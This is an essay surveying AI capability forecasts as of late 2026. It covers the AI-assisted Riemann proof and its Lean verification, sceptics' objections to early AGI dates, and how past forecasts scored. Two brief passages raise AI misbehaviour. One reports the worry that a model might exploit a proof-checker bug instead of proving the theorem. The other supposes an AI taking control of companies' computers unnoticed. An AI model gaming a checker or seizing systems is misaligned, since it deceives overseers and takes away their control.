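Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

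The argument descends from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who studied a version of the hypothesis that concerns equations instead of primes. To limit how many solutions an equation can have, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution several times over, in the way that (x − 1)³ is zero three times over at x = 1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros when repeats count separately. If it is zero m times over at each of N solutions, then:

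N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

More repeats give a tighter limit. But repeated zeros come from calculus, and nobody knew a good equivalent for whole numbers, which can't be differentiated. Claude suggested using theta lifts, a known way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift would take the place of one repeat, and Claude proposed chaining about √X of them together. Alpöge expected that line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

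Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct after four checks:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
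- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
- Every step is valid, according to several proof checkers written in different programming languages.

The last check uses several programs because any one of them might have a bug. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this became a greater worry in 2026, when AI got good at finding such bugs and people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including one Breitner wrote, come with their own proof that they can't accept a false argument.

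These checks show that the theorem is true but don't explain why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked the theorem the least "digested" of three results announced that day. After a first look, he thought the proof drew on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

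### Whether the proofs settle the question

In 2021 critics called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together pieces of text without understanding them. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the phrase as a joke at the critics' expense. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he objects to people who name a feat that would change their minds and then choose another once AI achieves it.

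Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the Riemann hypothesis was not chosen after the fact because it happened to be easy for AI. People had named it as a warning sign decades in advance, and a week before the solution came, forecasters still expected one in about 2035. Before November, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, since a company that tries thousands of problems can publish the ones its models solve, and those may be weak evidence about the rest.

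In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replies that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the AI for months. Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof without him, and argues that if AGI had arrived, it wouldn't have needed his help.

That point is fair for this proof but weaker for AI in general. AI produced the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that most of the more than 370 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The results also don't depend on one company's model. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem, on 23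 November. The two proofs gave different lower bounds.

These discoveries often built on earlier human work, though. OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, at a cost of at least $15 million in computing. According to Aaronson, everyone involved agrees that the solution built on an approach by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A result that uses earlier work can still be a discovery, as Einstein's were, but the problem's fame is a poor guide to how far the AI had to go beyond published work.

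The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of OpenAI's October results, went further from existing work. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical construction unlike the two standard ones. Her account is evidence against the view that models only recombine familiar methods, unless "recombine" is defined so broadly that it also covers most human mathematics.

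### Practice, checking and posed problems

A better objection is that mathematics suits AI unusually well. As with the ARC puzzles, developers can train models on millions of automatically checked problems. After that much practice, an unsolved problem may be a familiar kind of task, even though its answer is new. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test".

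*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. It quotes Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on Navier–Stokes, calling that result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could only play chess, and its victory was no sign that machines would soon do other intellectual work. The comparison only partly fits language models, because the models that find proofs can also write programs and answer questions about law. A proof may also need a concept that nobody has defined yet, whereas the legal moves in chess follow from a short list of rules.

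Hassabis proposes a different test in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, where he says that AGI should invent its own hypotheses about science, "not just prove existing ones". He asks whether a system that can play Go at the level of a world champion could also have invented the game. On this view, people did an essential part of the work on every problem above by deciding it was worth posing.

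The distinction is real but less sharp than it sounds. A long proof consists of many smaller statements, and anyone looking for the proof has to guess which are true and useful before proving them. The idea of chaining √X theta lifts was a conjecture of this kind. But the model had a fixed final goal, and a checker could verify whether it had reached it, whereas Einstein had to come up with the equations of general relativity himself.

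Tao (2026) explains why the choice of question matters even in mathematics. He wrote in September that solving Navier–Stokes would make little difference to weather forecasting, because engineers already know how well their simulations work. Mathematicians valued the problem partly because working on it could lead to further progress, and he worried that an AI solution might spoil it for that purpose.

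Some direct evidence on judging new theories comes from a test of a weak model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of competing scientific explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an invisible medium called the aether. The model had to pick the explanation in each pair that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87 percent of the time when the theories were named, but only 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when they were disguised. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time even in disguise. It may have judged that case well, or it may have recognised a famous episode in physics. The test had only five cases, two of them invented, so the result is more a reason to repeat the test on current models than a finding about them.

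### Discoveries in materials and genetics

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, ran a modern cut-off test outside mathematics. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. They counted an answer as a discovery if it exactly matched one in a test set from after the model's training data ended. The models made such discoveries, and made more when the training data contained more facts that appeared only once.

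The explanation starts with an old way to estimate how much is still unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20 in 100. By the same reasoning, training data with many one-off facts suggests that there are many more true facts outside it. A model trained on such data should give more probability to statements it has never seen. Some will be discoveries and others will be plausible mistakes, in this ratio:

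discoveries / plausible mistakes = γ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the average chance that one of the model's plausible new guesses is true. If γ is 10 percent, the model makes nine such mistakes for every discovery. On this account, going beyond the data produces both the mistakes and the discoveries.

These discoveries are small. A new compound with the right properties is much closer to the training data than a new theory of why compounds have those properties. But the discoveries show that models can find facts beyond their training data in fields other than mathematics, and that how often they do depends on what the data contains.

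The ratio also helps to explain why discoveries came first in mathematics. If each guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, 30 independent guesses give a 96 percent chance of at least one success. A proof checker can find a correct proof among them with little computation, while a chemist might have to make 30 compounds. AI research falls in between, because its results are measurable but its experiments can be slow and expensive. The proofs of 2026 are therefore a good reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner, but a weaker reason to expect AI that matches the best experts at nearly everything.

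## Arguments that current methods will stall or spread slowly

People reject early dates for different reasons. Some think current methods will never produce AI that matches people at most work. Others expect such AI but think it will take longer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mainly on what happens afterwards, and expect society to take decades to reorganise around AI however capable it becomes. People often cite these views together, although evidence against one may not weaken the others.

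| Sceptic | Objection | What it puts in doubt | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Predicting text doesn't teach a model how the physical world works | Capability of current methods | None for human-level AI |
| Richard Sutton | Models don't learn from their own experience | Capability of current methods | AGI in 5, 10 or even 20 years |
| Gary Marcus | Models are unreliable and the money may run out | Capability and speed | No AGI in 2027 |
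| Dwarkesh Patel, in 2025 | Models don't improve on the job | Speed | 2032; since November 2026, by 2030 |
| Several critics | Much valuable work has no quick check | Speed outside checkable fields | None |
| Ege Erdil | Chips, data and the rest of the economy hold AI back | Speed | 2040 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Organisations adopt technology slowly | Effects | Decades |

Aaronson objects to sceptics changing their test whenever AI passes it. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Sceptics can avoid the charge of changing their test by naming in advance an observation that would refute their argument.

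### LeCun and the physical world

In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun answers "Absolutely no" when discussing whether today's models will lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments compares a language model's training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends the brain signals along roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second:

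16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes a second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He was still making this argument in late November, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

The comparison counts bytes, but most of the bytes a child sees add little information because each moment looks nearly identical to the one before. People born blind also develop normal intelligence without any of this visual data, though LeCun could reply that they still learn from touch and movement. The leading models now learn from images as well as text and, through reinforcement learning, from the results of their own attempts.

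LeCun also argues that an intelligent system has to predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models are "completely incapable" of this. The word "completely" is now hard to defend, because models have learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people need. They could hardly do this without some idea of what each action would change, though the games take place on a small grid with fixed rules. IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October, LeCun pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as calling language models "completely useless" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings.

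LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. This is a large concession, because the automated coder (AC) needs only coding, and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) works mostly with code, mathematics and experiments that run on computers. LeCun could therefore be right about cars and household robots even if SAR arrives in 2027. To rule out human-level AI soon afterwards, he would also have to show that automated researchers couldn't find the method he thinks is missing. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he responded in Seoul that AI will advance gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't appear suddenly. His arguments about text and vision don't support this prediction about speed.

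A system built around a language model would refute LeCun's main claim if it could learn to drive, or to do housework in an unfamiliar home, after a few hours of practice. No system did so in 2026. LeCun's approach is also unproven. FutureSearch reports that his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build models that learn from video and physical interaction, and that he has indicated it may not have a product for about five years. FutureSearch gives a 21 percent chance that such a model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

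### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks the main problem is that models depend on human data. In a July 2026 lecture, he argued that language models learn to behave like people but have no goals or rewards of their own, so they can't judge whether their actions worked. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports that he said these models pass on human knowledge but can't discover anything new, and that high-quality human data is running out. An agent that learns by acting and observing the results would generate new data as it improved.

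Sutton's goals differ from LeCun's, although people often group the two together. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports that Sutton considers it "extremely narrow" to treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. He thinks a model should be able to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" In his proposed design, OaK (options and knowledge), an agent sets its own subproblems. It learns a skill for bringing about each feature of its situation that matters, then plans in large steps by combining these skills. Sutton admits that nobody can fully build this yet.

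Sutton's claim about discovery went out of date within months, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But developers train models in mathematics by rewarding correct answers, and Sutton cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems this way, as a success for learning from experience. The discoveries of autumn 2026 therefore count against his description of current models but support the kind of training he recommends.

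Sutton's objection that models stop learning once training ends is harder to answer. In an October podcast, described in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and the agent must keep updating it. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills, "totally curable". If he is right about that, continual learning may arrive sooner than many other sceptics expect.

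Sutton's dates are not especially late. He said in July 2026 that AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years (2031, 2036 or 2046). In an interview the same month (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), he cited an industry median of 2040 and said AGI could arrive ten years earlier or twenty years later than that.

His objection would fail if a model whose parameters stayed fixed after training could spend months in an unfamiliar job and, using only notes and files, come to perform as well as an experienced employee. Agents that keep notes have done something similar in short games, but no published result from 2026 covers months of work.

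### Marcus on reliability and money

Marcus told an audience in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. In mid-2026, Metaculus users also thought general AI was unlikely to arrive by 2027.

METR's results support his complaint about reliability, since Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon shrinks from hours to seconds when the required success rate rises from 50 to 99 percent. But reliability hasn't stalled. The longest time horizon at 80 percent success roughly quadrupled between November 2025 and April 2026. An AI that did a job for months with no more serious errors than a competent employee would refute his objection. In November 2026, none of the models that Epoch AI tested on its own work met the standard it expects of staff.

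Marcus also argues that the industry can't pay for itself. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a reported cost of $10 billion to develop the Claude 5.5 models. He notes that over six months, shares in Nvidia fell 29 percent, Oracle 35 percent and the data-centre company CoreWeave 54 percent. Nvidia has financed many of the companies that buy its chips, so if it became more cautious, they could be unable to build.

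A crash would affect the dates because most forecasts assume that computing power will keep growing. Suppose software and training compute each normally account for half of progress, and software is now improving 2.4 times as fast as before, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If growth in training compute then halved, overall progress would slow to about 1.45 times the original rate. Having less computing power for experiments would slow it further. A crash could therefore delay AGI by years without showing that current methods can't produce it, just as the dot-com crash ruined many companies but did not stop the internet from spreading.

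Marcus has warned of a financial disappointment since August 2023 and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Sustained profits that covered the cost of training new models would refute this part of his argument. He says Anthropic is the only leading model developer that has clearly made a profit, and only in a single quarter. Falling share prices are some evidence for his view, but investors can also lose money on a technology that works.

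### Patel's change of mind

Patel argued in 2025 that AI models do not learn on the job as people do. A new employee may be of little use in the first month but very valuable by the sixth, because they have learned from their mistakes and picked up how the company works. He compared training a model with teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and giving the next student written notes, a method that would teach nobody to play, however good the notes. His median estimate for when AI would learn on the job as well as a person was 2032. In an interview with Limitless that year, he gave AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040.

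By November 2026, Patel had moved to much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

Patel's new view is close to Kokotajlo's, that AI can automate AI research without being able to improve on the job, and then find a way to provide that ability. His reason for changing his mind was not that models had already learned to do this. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

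He attributes the change partly to evidence from inside the AI companies, including METR's report and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

Another was mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but concludes that those abilities matter less than they seem to, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without them. He thinks they matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas it leads to, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that improves its models, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

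Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, two years before its publication in 2017 by combining ideas that were already known. If many advances are like this, an AI with broad knowledge and great persistence could find them without an original theory. But a successful invention often looks obvious in hindsight, and the example doesn't show how many other plausible combinations researchers would have had to try.

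Patel's 2025 objection would be refuted if a model became steadily better at one company's work over six months, but no published result from 2026 shows a model doing so. His new forecast would be wrong if companies automated AI research and their models still couldn't learn a job through practice a few years later.

### Work without a quick check

Patel's new argument assumes that results in AI research are easy to check. A program's tests may finish in a minute, so a model can try thousands of versions during reinforcement learning. A manager who reorganises a department may wait two years to learn whether it helped, and even then the market may have caused the result.

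Luck makes slow feedback even less useful. To compare two strategies, the number of trials needed for each is roughly:

trials = 8 × (typical effect of luck / advantage of the better strategy)²

Suppose a company is comparing two sales strategies. Luck typically moves a salesperson's results by 50 percent in a quarter, and the better strategy adds 5 percent. The company would need about 800 quarterly results for each strategy for the expected difference between them to be twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might move it. A coding model could produce that many results in an afternoon, but few sales teams have so many comparable records, and companies rarely share theirs.

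New ideas can take even longer to assess, and a developer can't wait decades to give a model its reward. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discussed conceptual breakthroughs whose value takes up to a century to become clear. For example, Bernhard Riemann set out the mathematics of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein completed a theory of gravity that depended on it in 1915.

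Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, thinks this problem affects AI research too. Before a model can improve on a metric, someone has to define one that rises only when the model really gets better. Wu considers this most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good metrics exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one task often work on others. Researchers developed the transformer for translation and first used reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding.

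Wu also argues that better models need better data, which automated researchers may not be able to produce. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from generating synthetic examples. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI to be able to do them too.

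This is a good answer about pretraining but a weaker one about learning to manage people or run a sales campaign, because filtering text can't supply records that companies never made public. Patel's forecast therefore depends on skill at checkable work carrying over to work that is hard to check. METR's finding that models have become better at designing evaluations is weak evidence that skill carries over in this way.

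AI may progress slowly even on tasks whose results are easy to check. OpenAI's agents still usually fail at complex inference code, although a computer can test whether such code works and how fast it runs.

If this objection is right, models will improve more slowly at work that is hard to check than at work that is easy to check, though they may eventually do the hard-to-check work too. Equally rapid progress on both would refute it. Evidence from 2026 shows progress on both, but much more on work that is easy to check.

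### Erdil's bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. His main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about how far AI can improve itself through software alone. In their debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that within the next three years, AI will speed up its own development enough to make ten years of progress in perhaps six months, using a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not.

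Patel expects AI research to make as much progress in one year as it did in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If software accounts for half to two thirds of normal progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software would have to improve 8.5 to 11 times as fast as before. If computing power for experiments also stays on its old trend, researchers would have to work about 70 to 120 times as fast under Cotra's formula. The highest speed-up that Anthropic's employees have reported is 12x. Automated researchers might reach the required speeds, since a company can run many copies day and night, but the copies would share the same chips for experiments.

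Erdil's 2040 median includes the chance of an early explosion. Suppose that chance is 20 percent by 2029, and that an explosion would lead to full automation by 2040. His median implies a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2040, so other routes must account for the remaining 30 points. In the 80 percent of cases with no early explosion, the chance of full automation by 2040 is therefore 30/80, or about 38 percent. If 2029 passes without an explosion, Erdil's median should move later unless other evidence favors an earlier date.

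Erdil has already moved in the other direction, to a date around 15 years earlier than his old one. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected that automating everything a remote worker does would take about 30 years. Tamay Besiroglu, interviewed with him, thought it would take about five years, or 20 percent, less.

Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* presents a 2025 economic argument based on the Industrial Revolution, in which more horsepower was only part of what changed. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and each made the others more useful. On this view, a large supply of intelligent software would also need many other changes before it transformed the economy.

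Amdahl's law limits how much automating one sector can raise total output. Patel puts information technology at about 1 percent of the economy, so if AI did all of that work instantly and nothing else changed, total output would rise by only about 1 percent. Patel replies that the important product of automated AI research is better AI, which could then take on the other 99 percent.

That reply works only if AI becomes good at the rest. Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed Moravec's paradox in a podcast debate published by Epoch AI, Erdil's former employer. The paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking or using common sense, are often hard for machines. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, but people have done formal mathematics for only a few thousand. The 2026 proofs fit this pattern, so they are weaker evidence against Erdil's view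 than against the view that mathematics is the hardest human ability.

Erdil has also made testable predictions for 2027. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online games shop Steam, and robots to be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Success at both would show that practical skills are catching up, but he already expects this and his median is still 2040. An intelligence explosion before 2029 would suggest that he had underestimated its probability, but it wouldn't strictly refute him, since he gives it up to a 20 percent chance.

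METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is evidence that the feedback loop has begun. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing, so the finding doesn't show whether the loop can continue with a fixed supply.

### Capable AI and slow institutions

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A new method can spread among researchers in weeks, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and perhaps wait for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

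Their argument adds a delay to whatever date a forecaster gives for the technology:

date of large effects = date of capability + time for adoption

Factories took two to four decades to benefit from electricity. If AI could do most office work in 2028 and adoption took as long, the large effects would come between 2048 and 2068.

One reply is that capable AI could do much of the work of fitting itself into an organisation, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. AI could write the software, retrain the staff and prepare the safety case. New companies built around AI could also replace those that are slow to adopt it. Companies would still need regulators' approval and customers' trust, so the argument for a shorter delay is more convincing in software than in medicine.

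Adoption can also be very fast when AI developers use their own systems. Claude, for example, does a growing share of Anthropic's research. A few AI companies could automate their own research while hospitals and banks carried on much as before, so slow adoption is a poor reason to expect a late SAR.

The evidence from the wider economy fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Marcus said in Dubai that about 90 percent of companies investing in AI have seen no return. If the economy grew at several times its usual rate within a few years of the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), that would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, but nobody can test this until TED-AI exists.

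They also make two predictions about capability that could be proved wrong sooner. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think uncertainty in the world limits performance at these tasks more than a lack of intelligence does. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't test this view, because whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on uncertain events.

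Slow adoption is also less reassuring about risk than about jobs. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) distinguishes the date when AI noticeably affects the physical world from the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If an AI had taken control of a few companies' computers, the second date might pass while economic statistics still looked normal. Narayanan therefore needs a separate argument that people can keep capable AI under control, which was one of the main subjects of his 2025 debate with Kokotajlo (Limitless, *AI DEBATE*).

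## How earlier forecasts have scored

Most of the forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026 underestimated how fast AI would progress. AI researchers had previously promised human-level machines and been wrong, as people who reject early dates often point out.

### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took 40. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", which is perhaps the field's best-known failed forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. But people can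 have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, so this expectation doesn't narrow his claim about what machines would be capable of. Machines couldn't do all that work by 1980, and they still can't.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

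Other researchers were more cautious than their reputation suggests. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists several plain errors in the article. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected AI at adult human level within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent after more than 50 years. The first two groups, about three fifths of respondents, had turned out to be wrong by 2022, but the third and largest group may still be right.

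In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, since the number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023 and there is still a shortage. Those figures show that the career advice was bad, but they are weaker evidence about how well AI reads scans, because a job can survive after a machine has mastered one of its tasks.

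The same site lists three forecasts that company leaders made for 2025 as misses. Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human. Only one of the five forecasts the site has settled came true. Yet Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

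These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. A pass-or-fail grade treats a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. By August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for about three workdays for every human workday, so Altman's forecast was perhaps a year early for his own company, though it was further off for most employers. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, so its score of one in five isn't an estimate of how often company leaders are right.

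### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts by AI researchers had a better record than those of the field's founders. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers against events up to 2023 and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Forecasters in a tournament that ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, did worse on AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts. They worked in teams, and the institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by a given year. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the answers:

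| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

About 30 superforecasters and only five AI experts answered. Participants also forecast when a system would be able to pass four tests much like those in Metaculus's general AI question, with an Atari game in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

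A survey after the tournament gives some reason to doubt how settled these views were. Superforecasters gave a 3.8 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, and a 3 percent chance by 2100. Experts gave 16 and 10 percent. The chance by 2100 should be at least as high as the chance by 2070, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The 2070 question called the event "transformative AI", and that label alone may have changed the answers.

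By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
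| Best score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, we could multiply each group's probabilities together, and the experts' product would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But language models improving faster than expected would explain all four results. If that was the only surprise, the four questions provide little more evidence than one, and on any one of them the experts' probability was only two to four times as high.

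The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' better results on AI may therefore be due partly to general optimism about technology, as well as to knowledge of the field.

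Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. It also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100.

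### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts that 421 people made in an online survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
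|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches an expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

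Their largest economic error was on revenue. Many respondents assumed it would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, made formal forecasts as a LEAP panelist that August. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI passed 32 percent in 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most other panelists'. The outcomes fell outside the ranges he gave for these two forecasts but within the ranges for his other three.

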